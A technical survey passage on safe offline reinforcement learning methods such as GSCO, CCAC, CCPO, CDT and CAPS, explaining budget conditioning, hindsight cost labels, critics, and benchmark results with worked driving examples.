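This kind of guarantee doesn't strictly require invertibility. With a CVAE, the divergence between the policies also can't exceed the divergence between the latent distributions, so a KL limit would protect LSPC's encoder in the same way. But many of a CVAE's latent coordinates may have no effect on the action, and the limit would penalise changes to those too. The flow avoids this because its invertibility makes the two divergences equal.

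Some individual actions can change a lot even when the probabilities change little. Suppose a flow has learned that half the drivers steer left around an object and half steer right. It has to stretch the narrow band of latent values between the two groups, for example by mapping a band of width 0.1 to steering values from $-0.3$ to 0.3. Moving the centre of the latent distribution by 0.2 changes the probability of steering right by at most 8 percentage points, but a latent value that crosses the whole band changes the steering by 0.6. *Geometric Control of Out-of-Distribution Shift in Safe Offline RL* bounds both kinds of change, using total variation for probabilities and the Wasserstein distance for how far actions move.

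### GSCO in tests

*Geometric Control of Out-of-Distribution Shift in Safe Offline RL* reports low violation rates and competitive rewards on several benchmarks. Wang and Zhang used GSCO as a baseline for their own method on 17 DSRL tasks, with a cost limit of 10 and three random seeds.

| Method | BulletSafetyGym reward / cost | MetaDrive reward / cost | Tasks over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSCO | 0.52 / 0.07 | 0.42 / 0.15 | 0 of 17 |
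| LSPC | 0.50 / 0.88 | 0.71 / 1.09 | 8 of 17 |
| FISOR | 0.43 / 0.17 | 0.40 / 0.38 | 1 of 17 |

GSCO's highest cost on any task was 0.54 times the limit, but its caution lowered its reward on the driving tasks. On the five MetaDrive tasks where LSPC also met the limit, GSCO averaged a reward of 0.48, compared with 0.77 for LSPC. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the divergence limit from that of the feasibility weighting, which alone could account for much of the low cost.

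### Critic errors that can still cause violations

A limit on divergence only keeps a policy close to its starting point, which may be unsafe. Suppose GSCO's feasibility estimate wrongly treats overtaking as safe, and the flow learns to overtake on a third of visits. With a KL limit of 0.02, the refiner can't reduce that share below about 24%, even if other evidence shows that overtaking is dangerous. A tighter limit would keep the share even closer to a third.

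In LSPC, the corresponding mistake is underestimating an action's future cost. The CVAE then gives the action too much weight, and the reward encoder may learn to choose it whenever it lies within the latent bound. Errors in the reward critic can also make LSPC less safe by giving too much weight to a costly action that the decoder can still produce.

FOCAL uses the same hazard critic to select transitions, set the latent scale and filter candidates, so these three checks give less protection than they appear to. If the critic rates overtaking at $-0.5$ instead of 3, $V_h$ behind the lorry falls from $-0.79$ to $-0.97$. FOCAL then trains on overtaking, widens its latent samples slightly and lets overtaking through the filter. Overtaking then becomes the preferred action because it has a high reward value.

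## How CCAC conditions critics and actor on a cost budget

CCAC gives its critics and actor the remaining cost budget as an input, so the same network can overtake a lorry when 20 units of budget are left and stay behind it when 2 are left. LSPC and FOCAL learn how cautious to be in each state, but neither can drive more carefully once a trip has used most of its cost limit.

### The remaining budget as part of the state

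Online reinforcement learning already had a method of this kind. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add the remaining budget $\kappa_t$ to the state, start it at the cost limit and update it after every step:

$$\kappa_{t+1}=\frac{\kappa_t-c_t}{\gamma},\qquad \kappa_1=\kappa.$$

The update divides by $\gamma$ because later costs are discounted, so the same budget covers more of them. With $\gamma=0.99$, a car that incurs a cost of 1 from a budget of 10 has 9.09 left. Sootla and colleagues set this discount factor to 1 in their experiments, which reduces the update to subtraction.

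While the budget is negative, a fixed penalty replaces the reward. Costs can't be negative, so a car that exceeds its budget receives the penalty for the rest of the trip. The task no longer has a separate constraint, so any standard algorithm can train on it. If the penalty were infinite, a policy that avoided it would keep every episode within the limit, which is stricter than keeping only the average within it. In practice the penalty has to be finite. On a double-pendulum task, penalties of 10,000 or more produced more outlying episodes than a penalty of 100, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical problems.

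The policy needs the remaining budget as an input. When Sootla and colleagues removed it from the double-pendulum state but kept the penalty, the policy stayed far below the limit and did the task much worse, apparently because it had no information about the remaining budget. The removal did little harm on a simpler pendulum task, where every episode started from nearly the same position and the budget at any given moment was therefore nearly the same across episodes.

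One policy can also work for several cost limits, because the limit is only the starting value of $\kappa_t$. Policies trained with a limit of 60 did about as well at 40 and 80 as policies trained for those limits, except that a few episodes exceeded the limit. Drawing the starting budget at random between 5 and 100 during training made the policies safer at these other limits.

Sauté RL needs an agent that can exceed its cost budget, receive the penalty and try again. An offline method can learn only from recorded data, and the drivers in that data were not given a budget.

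### Budget labels from hindsight

Guo and colleagues supply the missing budgets after the fact. Each trajectory's total cost becomes its initial budget, and CCAC then subtracts the recorded costs one by one:

$$\kappa_1=\sum_{t=1}^{T}c_t,\qquad \kappa_{t+1}=\kappa_t-c_t.$$

The label $\kappa_t$ is therefore the total cost that the driver incurred from step $t$ to the end of the trip. If a five-step trip has costs 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, the labels are 3, 3, 2, 2 and 1, and the budget reaches zero when the trip ends.

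During training, CCAC also draws a budget $\bar\kappa$ from the dataset and compares each pair's label with it. A pair is over budget if its label exceeds $\bar\kappa$. With $\bar\kappa=2$, the five steps are classified as follows.

| Step | Cost | Label $\kappa_t$ | Against a budget of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | Over budget |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Over budget |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | Within budget |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | Within budget |
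| 5 | 1 | 1 | Within budget |

Guo and colleagues treat the budget as the cause of the behaviour. Instead of many drivers with different habits, they assume a single behaviour policy $\pi_b(a\mid s,\kappa)$ that drives recklessly when the budget $\kappa$ is 40 and carefully when it is 2. CCAC can then learn from a mixed dataset without blending the two styles, provided that a trip's total cost reflects how the driver drove.

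Labels of this kind are not enough by themselves. Guo and colleagues built a baseline called CQL-Sauté, which adds the remaining budget to the state and trains with conservative Q-learning, an offline algorithm that lowers the estimated reward of actions outside the data. Its cost exceeded the limit on five of nine tasks and averaged 2.29 times the limit. They attribute this to distribution shift. The labels may also contribute, because no recorded trip can exceed a budget equal to its own total cost, so a penalty for overspending would never appear in the data.

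### Generating over-budget pairs

CCAC instead trains its cost critic on examples of what each budget doesn't allow. The dataset contains some, but Guo and colleagues found that they helped only a little, so CCAC generates more with a constraint-conditioned VAE. Its encoder $q$ and decoder $p$ maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,\kappa)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid s,a,\kappa)}\big[\log p(s,a\mid z,\kappa)\big]-w\,D_{KL}\big(q(z\mid s,a,\kappa)\,\|\,p(z\mid\kappa)\big)\Big],$$

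where $w$ is the weight of the KL term and $p(z\mid\kappa)$ is the prior.

Unlike LSPC's CVAE, the constraint-conditioned VAE takes only a budget and a latent vector. It generates a complete state, here a traffic situation, together with an action, and its output never controls the car. Generating complete states is harder than generating actions, and Guo and colleagues expect it to become a bottleneck as states and actions gain dimensions.

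A classifier then estimates the probability $p_{\text{over}}(s,a\mid\bar\kappa)$ that a pair is over budget. It trains on the labels described above with the usual loss for yes-or-no questions,

$$-y\log p_{\text{over}}(s,a\mid\bar\kappa)-(1-y)\log\big(1-p_{\text{over}}(s,a\mid\bar\kappa)\big),$$

where $y$ is 1 for an over-budget pair and 0 otherwise. Each batch also contains the VAE's reconstructions of the recorded pairs, with the same labels as the originals. This assumes that reconstructions resemble the originals and that similar actions in similar states lead to similar numbers of violations. The second assumption is weakest near a safety boundary, where a few centimetres can separate a clean pass from a violation.

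CCAC draws $\bar\kappa$ independently of the pair, so the score that minimises the loss is the share of similar recorded pairs whose labels exceed $\bar\kappa$. Suppose ten drivers overtook closely in similar traffic and six of them later incurred some cost. For a budget of zero, the score is 0.6. CCAC counts any score above 0.5 as over budget, so it counts close overtaking as over budget here, even though four of the drivers incurred no cost.

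A generator conditioned on a budget of zero can still produce over-budget pairs, partly because of the four lucky drivers. It imitates pairs recorded with that label, including the four clean overtakes, which the classifier then marks as over budget. The generator's own errors can produce others.

### The critics

The cost critic fits the Bellman equation on recorded data while keeping its average estimate for over-budget pairs above a floor $q_{\min}$:

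$$\min_{Q_c}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,\kappa)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\big(Q_c(s,a\mid\kappa)-\mathcal{T}^{\pi}Q_c(s,a\mid\kappa)\big)^2\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_{\kappa\sim\mathcal{D},\,(s,a)\sim\nu(\cdot\mid\kappa)}\big[Q_c(s,a\mid\kappa)\big]\ge q_{\min}.$$

Here $\mathcal{T}^{\pi}Q_c$ is the Bellman target, and $\nu$ is the distribution of generated pairs that the classifier marks as over budget. Guo and colleagues suggest setting $q_{\min}$, the floor on the critic's average estimate for these pairs, above the largest budget in the dataset. The term $-\lambda_c\big(\mathbb{E}_{\nu}[Q_c]-q_{\min}\big)$, with multiplier $\lambda_c$, is added to the loss to enforce the floor. If the floor is 60 and the average estimate is 12, $\lambda_c$ rises and the updates push the estimates up. Under its assumptions, the paper's Theorem 4.1 gives a multiplier large enough to reach the floor.

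The floor resembles CPQ's penalty on unfamiliar actions, but CCAC applies it to over-budget state-action pairs and generates the states as well as the actions. As in CPQ, this can also raise cost estimates for acceptable actions near the boundary. Guo and colleagues accept this because they saw only a mild increase in caution.

The floor applies to the average estimate, so an individual over-budget pair can still have a low estimate. For example, two pairs with estimates of 110 and 10 average 60, which satisfies the floor. With 20 units left, the pair estimated at 10 would still appear to be within budget.

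The reward critic minimises a Bellman error with no extra term. Its targets use actions from the current policy, so it is exposed to the extrapolation errors that IQL avoids. Guo and colleagues argue that the inflated cost estimates still keep the policy close to the data, much as lowering reward estimates does in conservative Q-learning.

To test this, they replaced the reward critic's training with IQL on five tasks and left the rest of CCAC unchanged. Average reward fell from 0.91 to 0.90 and average normalised cost from 0.47 to 0.43, and every task stayed within the cost limit. Errors in the reward critic therefore did little harm on these tasks. The experiment is weaker evidence for the proposed reason. If the classifier rates a swerve that isn't in the dataset as within budget, CCAC doesn't raise the swerve's cost estimate, so nothing in the objective directly steers the policy away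 from it.

### The actor and its multipliers

The actor $\pi(a\mid s,\kappa)$ maximises reward under a separate constraint for each budget in the dataset:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,\kappa)\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s,\kappa)}\big[Q_r(s,a\mid\kappa)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s,\kappa)}\big[Q_c(s,a\mid\kappa)\big]\le\kappa\;\;\text{for all }\kappa\in\mathcal{D}.$$

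An actor that did not receive $\kappa$ would have to satisfy all these constraints with the same behaviour, so the smallest budget in the dataset would decide how it drove. CCAC avoids this and trains with a Lagrangian in which the multiplier depends on the budget:

$$\min_{\lambda_a\ge 0}\;\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[Q_r(s,a\mid\kappa)\big]-\sum_{\kappa\in\mathcal{D}}\lambda_a(\kappa)\,\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[Q_c(s,a\mid\kappa)\big]-\kappa\Big).$$

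A small network represents $\lambda_a(\kappa)$, so nearby budgets get similar multipliers.

In the earlier Lagrangian example, squeezing past the lorry had a cost of 14, following it had a cost of 4, and following scored higher once the multiplier exceeded 0.6. With a budget of 20, both options are within the limit, so $\lambda_a(20)$ can fall to zero and the car squeezes past. With a budget of 5, the car may squeeze past on at most 10% of trips, which keeps $\lambda_a(5)$ near 0.6. With a budget of 3, both options exceed the limit, so $\lambda_a(3)$ keeps rising. An ordinary Lagrangian method would need a new training run for each limit.

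The constraint still averages over states. If the estimated future cost is 14 behind the lorry and 2 on an empty road, and the two situations are equally common, the average is 8. A policy that squeezes past the lorry then satisfies the constraint for a budget of 10, even though the estimated cost behind the lorry exceeds that budget.

CCAC also shares the mismatch between discounted cost critics and undiscounted limits. With $\gamma=0.99$, a policy that commits one violation every ten steps for 300 steps has a total cost of 30, but its discounted cost is about 9, which is within a budget of 10. The classifier reduces the problem because its labels are based on undiscounted cost. It would mark such driving as over budget, and the floor would then raise the estimate.

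The same construction extends to several kinds of cost. *CORMA* (2026) replaces the single budget with a vector of limits, for example one for collisions and one for speeding, and evaluates the policy by its largest normalised cost.

### Training in two stages and deployment

CCAC trains the VAE and the classifier until they converge, then holds them fixed while it trains the critics and the actor. If all of them trained together from the start, a poor VAE and classifier would give the cost critic wrong examples, and the actor would learn from the critic's errors. The published algorithm optionally allows some further training of the VAE and classifier during the second stage.

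Each iteration of the second stage runs as follows:

1. CCAC samples a batch of recorded transitions with their budget labels.
2. It draws a latent vector for each label and decodes it into a state-action pair.
3. The classifier marks the generated pairs that are over budget.
4. CCAC updates the cost critics and $\lambda_c$, then the reward critics, and then the actor and $\lambda_a$.

There are four critics of each kind, and the second stage lasts between 100,000 and 300,000 iterations, depending on the task.

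At deployment, only the actor is used. The user chooses an initial budget, and the car subtracts the cost of each step from it. A car that starts with 10 units and commits eight violations continues with $\kappa_t=2$, an input associated in the data with careful driving. Three more violations lower $\kappa_t$ to $-1$. Training labels are never negative, so the actor extrapolates from that point.

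Subtracting the exact cost works when the outcome of every action is certain. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, prove this for policies that choose only actions whose lowest achievable future cost fits the remaining budget. They also explain why the guarantee fails when outcomes are random.

Suppose a car with 3 units of cost budget left considers a lane change that has no immediate cost. With probability 0.8 it leads to a clear road, where the car could avoid all further cost. With probability 0.2 it leads into dense traffic, where even the safest driving costs 10. The lowest expected cost is 2, so the lane change fits the budget. But on the clear road the car still has 3 units left and may incur that much cost. If it does, the expected cost of the lane change is $0.8\times 3+0.2\times 10=4.4$, over the budget of 3. CCAC uses the same exact subtraction, so accurate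 critics would not remove this problem.

### What "out-of-distribution" means in CCAC

Guo and colleagues call over-budget pairs out-of-distribution (OOD). Elsewhere in offline reinforcement learning, the term describes pairs that the dataset doesn't represent, whatever their cost, so the two meanings only partly overlap.

If squeezing past a lorry appears thousands of times in the records, a critic can estimate its consequences without extrapolating. CCAC still labels the manoeuvre out-of-distribution (OOD) if the remaining budget is 5, but not if it is 20. Conversely, a gentle lane change at a speed that no driver used is OOD in the usual sense, but CCAC treats it as in-distribution if the classifier predicts little cost. Theorem 4.1 even assumes that the over-budget pairs lie within the range of the recorded data.

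CCAC treats unsafe actions as unfamiliar, the reverse of CPQ (Xu et al.), which treats unfamiliar actions as unsafe. CCAC guards against high-cost behaviour, and it covers unfamiliar actions only when its generator produces them and its classifier flags them.

Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their definition differs from the usual one. They argue that inflating the cost of over-budget pairs also solves the usual problem, and they offer the IQL experiment as evidence.

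### How timing and chance affect the labels

A budget label records what happened after an action, whether or not the action caused it. In the five-step example, the first step has no cost itself but is over budget because of three later violations. The last step is a violation but is within budget. Similarly, if a driver keeps a safe distance for a minute and then cuts in on another car, that minute gets the same high label as the moments before the cut-in.

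Time has a similar effect. Suppose a driver who always drives the same way commits one violation every 30 steps over a 300-step trip. The label falls from 10 at the start to 1 at the end. With a budget of 5, the first 150 steps are over budget and the last 150 are within it. If the state doesn't include the time left, as in the motorway example, the classifier receives contradictory labels for the same behaviour and can only learn how common each label is.

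Averaging over many trips corrects some of this. If careful driving usually has low labels, a few trips that later went wrong won't lift its score above 0.5. But the 0.5 threshold compares the budget with the median future cost, while the constraint applies to the mean. An action with a future cost of 0 in 60% of cases and 100 in the rest has a median of 0 and a mean of 40, so it counts as within budget even when the budget is zero.

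Chance also affects the cost critic. Sauté RL fixes the budget before the episode starts, so the budget carries no information about how the episode will turn out. CCAC computes its labels from the outcome. Imagine a cost critic that simply returns the budget, so that $Q_c(s,a\mid\kappa)=\kappa$ for every recorded pair. Without discounting, and with a policy that repeats the recorded actions, the Bellman target is

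$$c_t+Q_c(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}\mid\kappa_{t+1})=c_t+\kappa_{t+1}=\kappa_t,$$

so the Bellman error is zero. Yet this critic doesn't distinguish safe actions from dangerous ones. The main pressure to tell them apart comes from the floor on over-budget pairs, which makes the classifier central to the method.

Suppose that nine of ten close overtakes have a cost of zero and the tenth has a cost of 20, for an average of 2. Only the nine zero-cost overtakes are labelled zero, so the Bellman term fits a cost estimate of zero for a budget of zero. The classifier's score is 0.1, so it doesn't mark overtaking as over budget either. The actor may then overtake with no budget left, at an expected cost of 2 each time. If six of the ten had incurred a cost, the classifier would have marked overtaking as over budget. The labels therefore identify actions that usually exceed the budget more reliably than actions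 that exceed it rarely but by a lot.

### Tests of the generator and the cost critic

Guo and colleagues varied the source of the over-budget pairs on the tasks where robots run under a speed limit or move in a circle. The standard version uses only generated pairs, and adding over-budget pairs from the dataset changed the results little. Removing the VAE and the classifier raised the cost substantially and lowered the reward moderately, and the dataset's over-budget pairs made up for only a small part of the lost performance.

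The CCAC paper concludes that the dataset has too few over-budget examples and that the generator's varied examples make up for the shortage. Cleaner labels could also explain the result. The recorded pairs carry raw hindsight labels, so a careful action counts as over budget if the policy that collected the data made a costly mistake later. The generated pairs have passed through a classifier that averages over similar cases. Because the ablation removed the generator and the classifier together, it can't show whether the extra variety or the cleaner labels mattered more. Applying the classifier to the recorded pairs would separate the two effects.

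In a second check, Guo and colleagues averaged the critic's output $Q_c$ for a range of budgets, separately over recorded pairs whose future cost fitted the budget and generated pairs that the classifier marked as over budget. The average stayed within the budget for the recorded pairs and exceeded it for the generated pairs, which is what training aims for.

This confirms that training reached its target, but it doesn't test accuracy. The over-budget pairs come from the same generator and classifier that trained the critic, so dangerous actions the classifier misses don't enter the average. The result for the other group is also easy to achieve, since a critic that always returned the budget, slightly reduced by discounting, would pass. Comparing $Q_c$ with the costs the finished policy incurs would be more informative.

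### Tests with other budgets

Guo and colleagues tested whether one trained policy can meet many cost limits by running CCAC with a range of initial budgets. They compared it with CQL-Sauté and two other adjustable methods: CDT, a transformer that predicts actions from a target reward and cost, and TREBI, which plans with a diffusion model. CCAC's actual cost rose with the budget and stayed below it, even for small budgets. CDT sometimes earned more reward but did not stay within the limit. CCAC also adapted to the budget when they removed the safe trajectories from its training data, which left every remaining trajectory with a total cost above the test budgets.

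Another test raised the budget halfway through the episode, from 5 to 10 on most tasks and from 10 to 20 on the speed-limit tasks. Budgets in the training data never rise, so this situation appears to be new to the policy. CCAC stayed within the budget without losing reward, while the other methods either exceeded it or lost a good deal of reward.

The test is easier for CCAC than it appears, because its actor receives only the current state and budget, with no memory of earlier steps. If a car's budget rises to 10 halfway through a trip, the actor receives the same input as it would for a car in the same state that started with a larger budget and has 10 left. CDT's input includes the recent history, so it contains a jump that never occurs in its training data. A sudden cut in the budget would be a harder test of safety, because a policy that ignored an increase would still stay within the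 new limit.

Later reruns by other groups were less favourable. Chemingui and colleagues ran the released CCAC code on eight BulletSafetyGym tasks with a cost limit of 5, and it exceeded the limit on four. In one task where a ball moves in a circle, the normalised cost was 10.19, compared with 0.00 in the original paper. The standard deviation across the three training runs was 17.65. Two runs with no cost and one at about 31 times the limit would give that standard deviation, so the average may reflect a single failed run. CCAC also exceeded a limit of 10 on three of seven SafetyGymnasium tasks.

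Brahmanage and Kumar tested CCAC on all 38 DSRL tasks and averaged the results over three cost limits. CCAC exceeded the limit on 16 tasks, 15 of them from SafetyGymnasium. On the nine MetaDrive tasks, which the original paper did not include, its cost was only 0.07 times the limit, but its average normalised reward was $-0.06$, below that of the least rewarding trajectory in the dataset. Driving states describe the surrounding traffic as well as the car, so the difficulty of generating whole states may partly explain these results, although neither group tested this.

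## Other ways to let one policy serve many cost limits

CCAC passes the remaining budget to its critics and actor. Other methods give the limit to a model that predicts actions from recent history, to a planner, or to a rule that accepts or rejects each action as the car drives.

### CCPO

The method closest to CCAC is CCPO, which learns online. *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced it for agents that can train under only a few cost limits but may later have to obey any limit. Its policy $\pi(a\mid s,\kappa)$ takes the limit for the whole episode, $\kappa$, as an input, so a car with a limit of 10 gets $\kappa = 10$ whether it has used none of its units or eight of them.

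CCPO's critics split each estimate into two vectors:

$$Q_f(s,a\mid\kappa)=\psi_f(s,a)^{\top}z_f(\kappa),\qquad f\in\{r,c\}.$$

The vector $\psi_c$ describes the state and action, while $z_c$ depends only on the limit. If overtaking has $\psi_c=(2,\,0.3)$, and training gives $z_c=(1,10)$ at a limit of 20 and $(1,20)$ at 40, the estimated costs of overtaking are 5 and 8. A smooth curve through the two $z_c$ vectors might pass through $(1,15)$ at a limit of 30, for an estimate of 6.5. The same curve serves every state and action, so training on a few limits can be enough.

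For each limit, CCPO then computes an improved action distribution directly:

$$q(a\mid s,\kappa)\propto\pi(a\mid s,\kappa)\exp\!\Big(\frac{Q_r(s,a\mid\kappa)-\lambda\,Q_c(s,a\mid\kappa)}{\eta}\Big).$$

Solving a small convex problem for each limit gives the multiplier $\lambda$ and the temperature $\eta$. In the Lagrangian example, squeezing past the lorry had a reward of 30 and a cost of 14, while following it had a reward of 24 and a cost of 4. If the current policy chooses each half the time and $\eta=1$, a limit of 10 gives $\lambda=0.56$ and a 60% chance of squeezing past, and a limit of 5 gives $\lambda=0.82$ and a 10% chance. The policy network then learns to imitate these distributions across many limits.

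Yao and colleagues trained CCPO at limits of 20, 40 and 60 and tested it at 13 limits from 10 to 70 on five simulated robot tasks. On DroneRun, CCPO exceeded the limit by 0.23 units on average. Two ordinary Lagrangian methods exceeded it by 8.7 and 11.3 even though they also received the limit as an input, so adding the input was not enough by itself.

They also tried blending policies trained for neighbouring limits. One blend exceeded the limit by 48 units on DroneRun, but by 0.22 on AntRun, where CCPO exceeded it by 3.13. Blending is risky when the policies solve a task differently, for example by passing an object on opposite sides.

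CCPO can run its policy under the cost limits it trains on and use the results to correct its critics, but an offline method has data only for the limits that its recorded trajectories happen to cover.

### Sequence models

The constrained decision transformer (CDT) uses no critics. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) trains a transformer, the kind of network behind large language models, to predict each recorded action. The transformer's inputs are the recent states and actions, along with two targets: the reward still to be earned and the cost still to be incurred. In training, these targets are computed in hindsight, like CCAC's budget labels. At deployment, the user might set targets of 80 for reward and 10 for cost, and after each step CDT subtracts the reward the car earned and the cost it incurred from the matching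 target.

With two targets, a user can ask for a combination of reward and cost that no driver achieved. Suppose the best recorded trip with a cost of 10 earned a reward of 400, and the user asks for 450 at that cost. The network could aim for the reward and exceed the cost limit, or stay within the limit and earn less. Its training objective doesn't favour either outcome.

CDT resolves the conflict by adding relabelled trips to the dataset. For an impossible pair of targets, it finds the recorded trip that earned the most within the cost limit. Suppose the targets are a reward of 450 and a cost of 10, and that trip earned 420 at a cost of 8. CDT adds a copy of the trip with every reward label raised by 30 and every cost label raised by 2, so the copy starts with the requested targets. The network then learns to imitate the best safe trip when given those targets.

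The safe trajectory with the highest reward may have achieved it by luck, so the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) filters out isolated trajectories with unusually good results and samples from several trajectories near the best one.

In tests on five tasks with a limit of 10, CDT stayed within the limit every time, with an average normalised cost of 0.72. Without the relabelled trips, CDT's average was 1.54, and it exceeded the limit on all five tasks. A plain transformer with a cost target averaged 4.42. Imitating only the safe trips also met the limit, but it earned an average reward of 71, compared with 83 for CDT.

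Relabelling addresses conflicts between the targets, but luck can mislead the network in a second way. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the policy that CDT would learn from unlimited data as

$$\pi_F(a\mid s)=\pi_b(a\mid s)\,\frac{P(F\mid s,a)}{P(F\mid s)},$$

where $F$ is the requested pair of reward and cost and $P$ gives the probability of obtaining it under the behaviour policy. The formula favours actions that often preceded the requested result. It doesn't ask what else those actions led to.

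Of the ten close overtakes in the previous section, nine had a cost of zero and one had a cost of 20. If a user requests zero cost and a reward that only overtaking can earn, braking can't produce that combination, so the formula gives overtaking all the probability, and the expected cost is 2. CCAC had the same problem with these trips, so removing the critics doesn't stop chance from affecting hindsight labels.

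Bai and colleagues bound the gap between requested and actual results by a constant times

$$\epsilon\Big(\frac{1}{\alpha_F}+2\Big)H^2.$$

Here $\epsilon$ measures how random the environment is, $H$ is the episode length, and $\alpha_F$ is a lower bound on the probability that the behaviour policy produces the requested pair. When $\alpha_F$ falls from 0.1 to 0.001, the bracket grows from 12 to 1,002. Pairs with high reward and low cost are often rare under the behaviour policy, so requests for them have the weakest guarantee.

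The bounds are too loose to certify a policy. With $\epsilon=0.001$, 300 steps and $\alpha_F=0.1$, the expression is already 1,080, although the total cost cannot exceed 300 when each step costs at most 1. The cost inequality also bounds the requested cost minus the actual cost, which is how far a policy stays below its target. A safety guarantee would have to bound how far the policy goes above it.

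Matching a cost target is different from obeying a limit. A trip with a total cost of 4 satisfies a limit of 10, but CDT originally labels it only as an example of a cost of 4. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision* (NeurIPS 2025) instead treats the cost target as a boundary and the reward target as flexible.

The method that Bai and colleagues propose, RCDT, keeps CDT's two targets and changes how much each trip counts in training. The weight of a trip with reward $R$ and cost $C$ is

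$$W=\exp(\alpha R)\;\text{sigmoid}\big(\beta\,(c_{\lim}-C)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the sensitivity to reward and cost. For $c_{\lim}=10$ and $\beta=0.5$, the second factor is 0.95 for a trip with a cost of 4 and 0.007 for one with a cost of 20. RCDT also trains a reward critic and a cost critic. The reward critic pulls the policy towards high-value actions, and the cost critic supplies a penalty whose multiplier rises when estimated cost exceeds a reference level.

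With these additions, critic errors can reach the policy and the reference cost levels tie training to particular limits, both of which CDT avoided. The critics also receive only the state and action, whereas the policy receives the targets too. They therefore give the same cost estimate whether the car would continue carefully after a request for a cost of 5 or quickly after a request for 40. CCAC's critics also receive the budget, so they can give a different estimate for each request. Bai and colleagues tested one trained policy at several limits on DSRL and report better combinations of reward and cost than earlier methods.

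Users of these models still have to choose a reward target without knowing which rewards are possible under the cost limit. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reduces this guesswork by running several pairs of reward and cost targets at once, because a single pair may not achieve both high reward and low cost. After each step, it subtracts the observed reward and cost from every pair. It enforces the user's cost limit during deployment.

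### Trajectory generators

Other methods use the cost limit to plan a stretch of driving. TREBI (2023) uses a diffusion model to generate safe trajectories. For the car, a trajectory could include approaching the lorry, overtaking it and returning to the lane, so the planner can account for the cost of the whole manoeuvre before the car begins it. *Safe Decoupled Guidance Diffusion* (2026) also generates trajectories.

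Researchers disagree about how adaptable TREBI is. Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2024), in *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, group it with methods that need a fixed limit during training. But Guo and colleagues ran it at several budgets in their CCAC experiments, so it can at least accept a new limit.

### Switching between policies

CAPS, the method that Chemingui and colleagues introduced before O3SRL, doesn't give the limit to any network. It trains one policy to maximise reward and another to minimise cost, and uses the limit to choose between their actions at each step. An action $a$ passes the test if

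$$c_{<t}+Q_c(s_t,a)\le\kappa,$$

where $c_{<t}$ is the cost incurred so far. The critic $Q_c$ estimates future cost on the assumption that the car takes action $a$ and then drives as safely as possible. CAPS executes the passing action with the highest estimated reward, or the action with the lowest estimated cost if none passes.

Behind the lorry, the reward policy might propose overtaking, which has a future cost of 4, and the cost policy might propose braking, which has a future cost of 1. Under a limit of 10, a car that has already used 5 units overtakes, because its total would be 9. A car that has already used 8 units brakes, because overtaking would bring its total to 12. The limit is just one number in this test, so changing it requires no retraining.

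The policies can come from any offline algorithm that produces action values. Chemingui and colleagues also built versions with four and eight policies, where the added policies trade reward for cost at intermediate rates. Four policies did somewhat better than two, and eight added little more. Each extra policy is quick to train because all of them share the same two critics.

CAPS earned much more reward when it estimated the cost of driving safely from that point on than when it estimated the cost of each policy separately. The separate estimates in principle describe the car's future more accurately, but they exceeded the limit so often that CAPS fell back on the lowest-cost action.

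When results were averaged over three limits, the version of CAPS built on IQL met the limit on 34 of the 38 DSRL tasks, and CDT met it on 19. With stricter limits of 10 on SafetyGymnasium and 5 elsewhere, the counts fell to 18 for CAPS and 11 for CDT.

The fallback policy, which minimises cost, may explain part of that fall. CAPS's policies share most of their network, which raises reward but makes the fallback worse at keeping cost low. On CarGoal1, the shared fallback in the IQL version incurred a cost of about 15, compared with about 10 when Chemingui and colleagues trained it separately. Even a car that always used the shared fallback would therefore exceed a limit of 10.

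The safety theorem for CAPS assumes a perfect cost critic. It bounds the expected future cost by

$$\max\{V_c(s),\;\kappa-c_{<t}\}+(T-t)\,\epsilon,$$

where $V_c(s)$ is the lowest achievable future cost. The quantity $\epsilon$ is the largest gap between the lowest achievable costs of two states that the same action can lead to. In a deterministic environment $\epsilon$ is zero, and the car stays within its limit whenever that is possible. If one lane change can lead either to a clear road with no further cost or to dense traffic with a cost of 10, $\epsilon$ is at least 10. Over 300 steps the bound then grows by 3,000.

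### Discounted cost and C2IQL

The test in CAPS adds past cost to future cost, so both must be in the same units. Chemingui and colleagues therefore define $Q_c$ without a discount. Most cost critics use a discount, which can make a large difference to the cost estimate over a long episode.

Consider an episode of 1,000 steps with a total cost of 10. If the cost is spread evenly, each step incurs 0.01, and at $\gamma=0.99$ the discounted total is

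$$\sum_{t=0}^{999}0.99^{t}\times 0.01\approx 1.$$

If the critic compares this value with a limit of 10, the policy appears to be nine units below the limit when it is already at it. The policy could incur 0.1 per step, for an actual cost of 100, and still appear to meet the limit.

Lowering the limit from 10 to 1 would correct this case but not others, because the discounted value depends on when the costs occur.

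| When the cost of 10 occurs | Discounted value at the start |
|---|---|
| One unit in each of the first ten steps | 9.6 |
| Evenly over 1,000 steps | 1.0 |
| One unit in each of the last ten steps | 0.0005 |

A limit of 1 would exclude the first episode, even though it is within the real limit, and would allow almost any amount of cost near the end of the last episode.

Removing the discount causes a different problem. *SaFormer* (2023) reports that BCQ-Lag and CPQ became extremely unstable, and produced policies that exceeded the cost limit, when their cost critics used $\gamma=1$. Without a discount, errors in the estimates no longer shrink as they pass back from step to step. Xu and colleagues define CPQ's constraint on discounted cost, which is internally consistent, but DSRL scores the policy on undiscounted cost.

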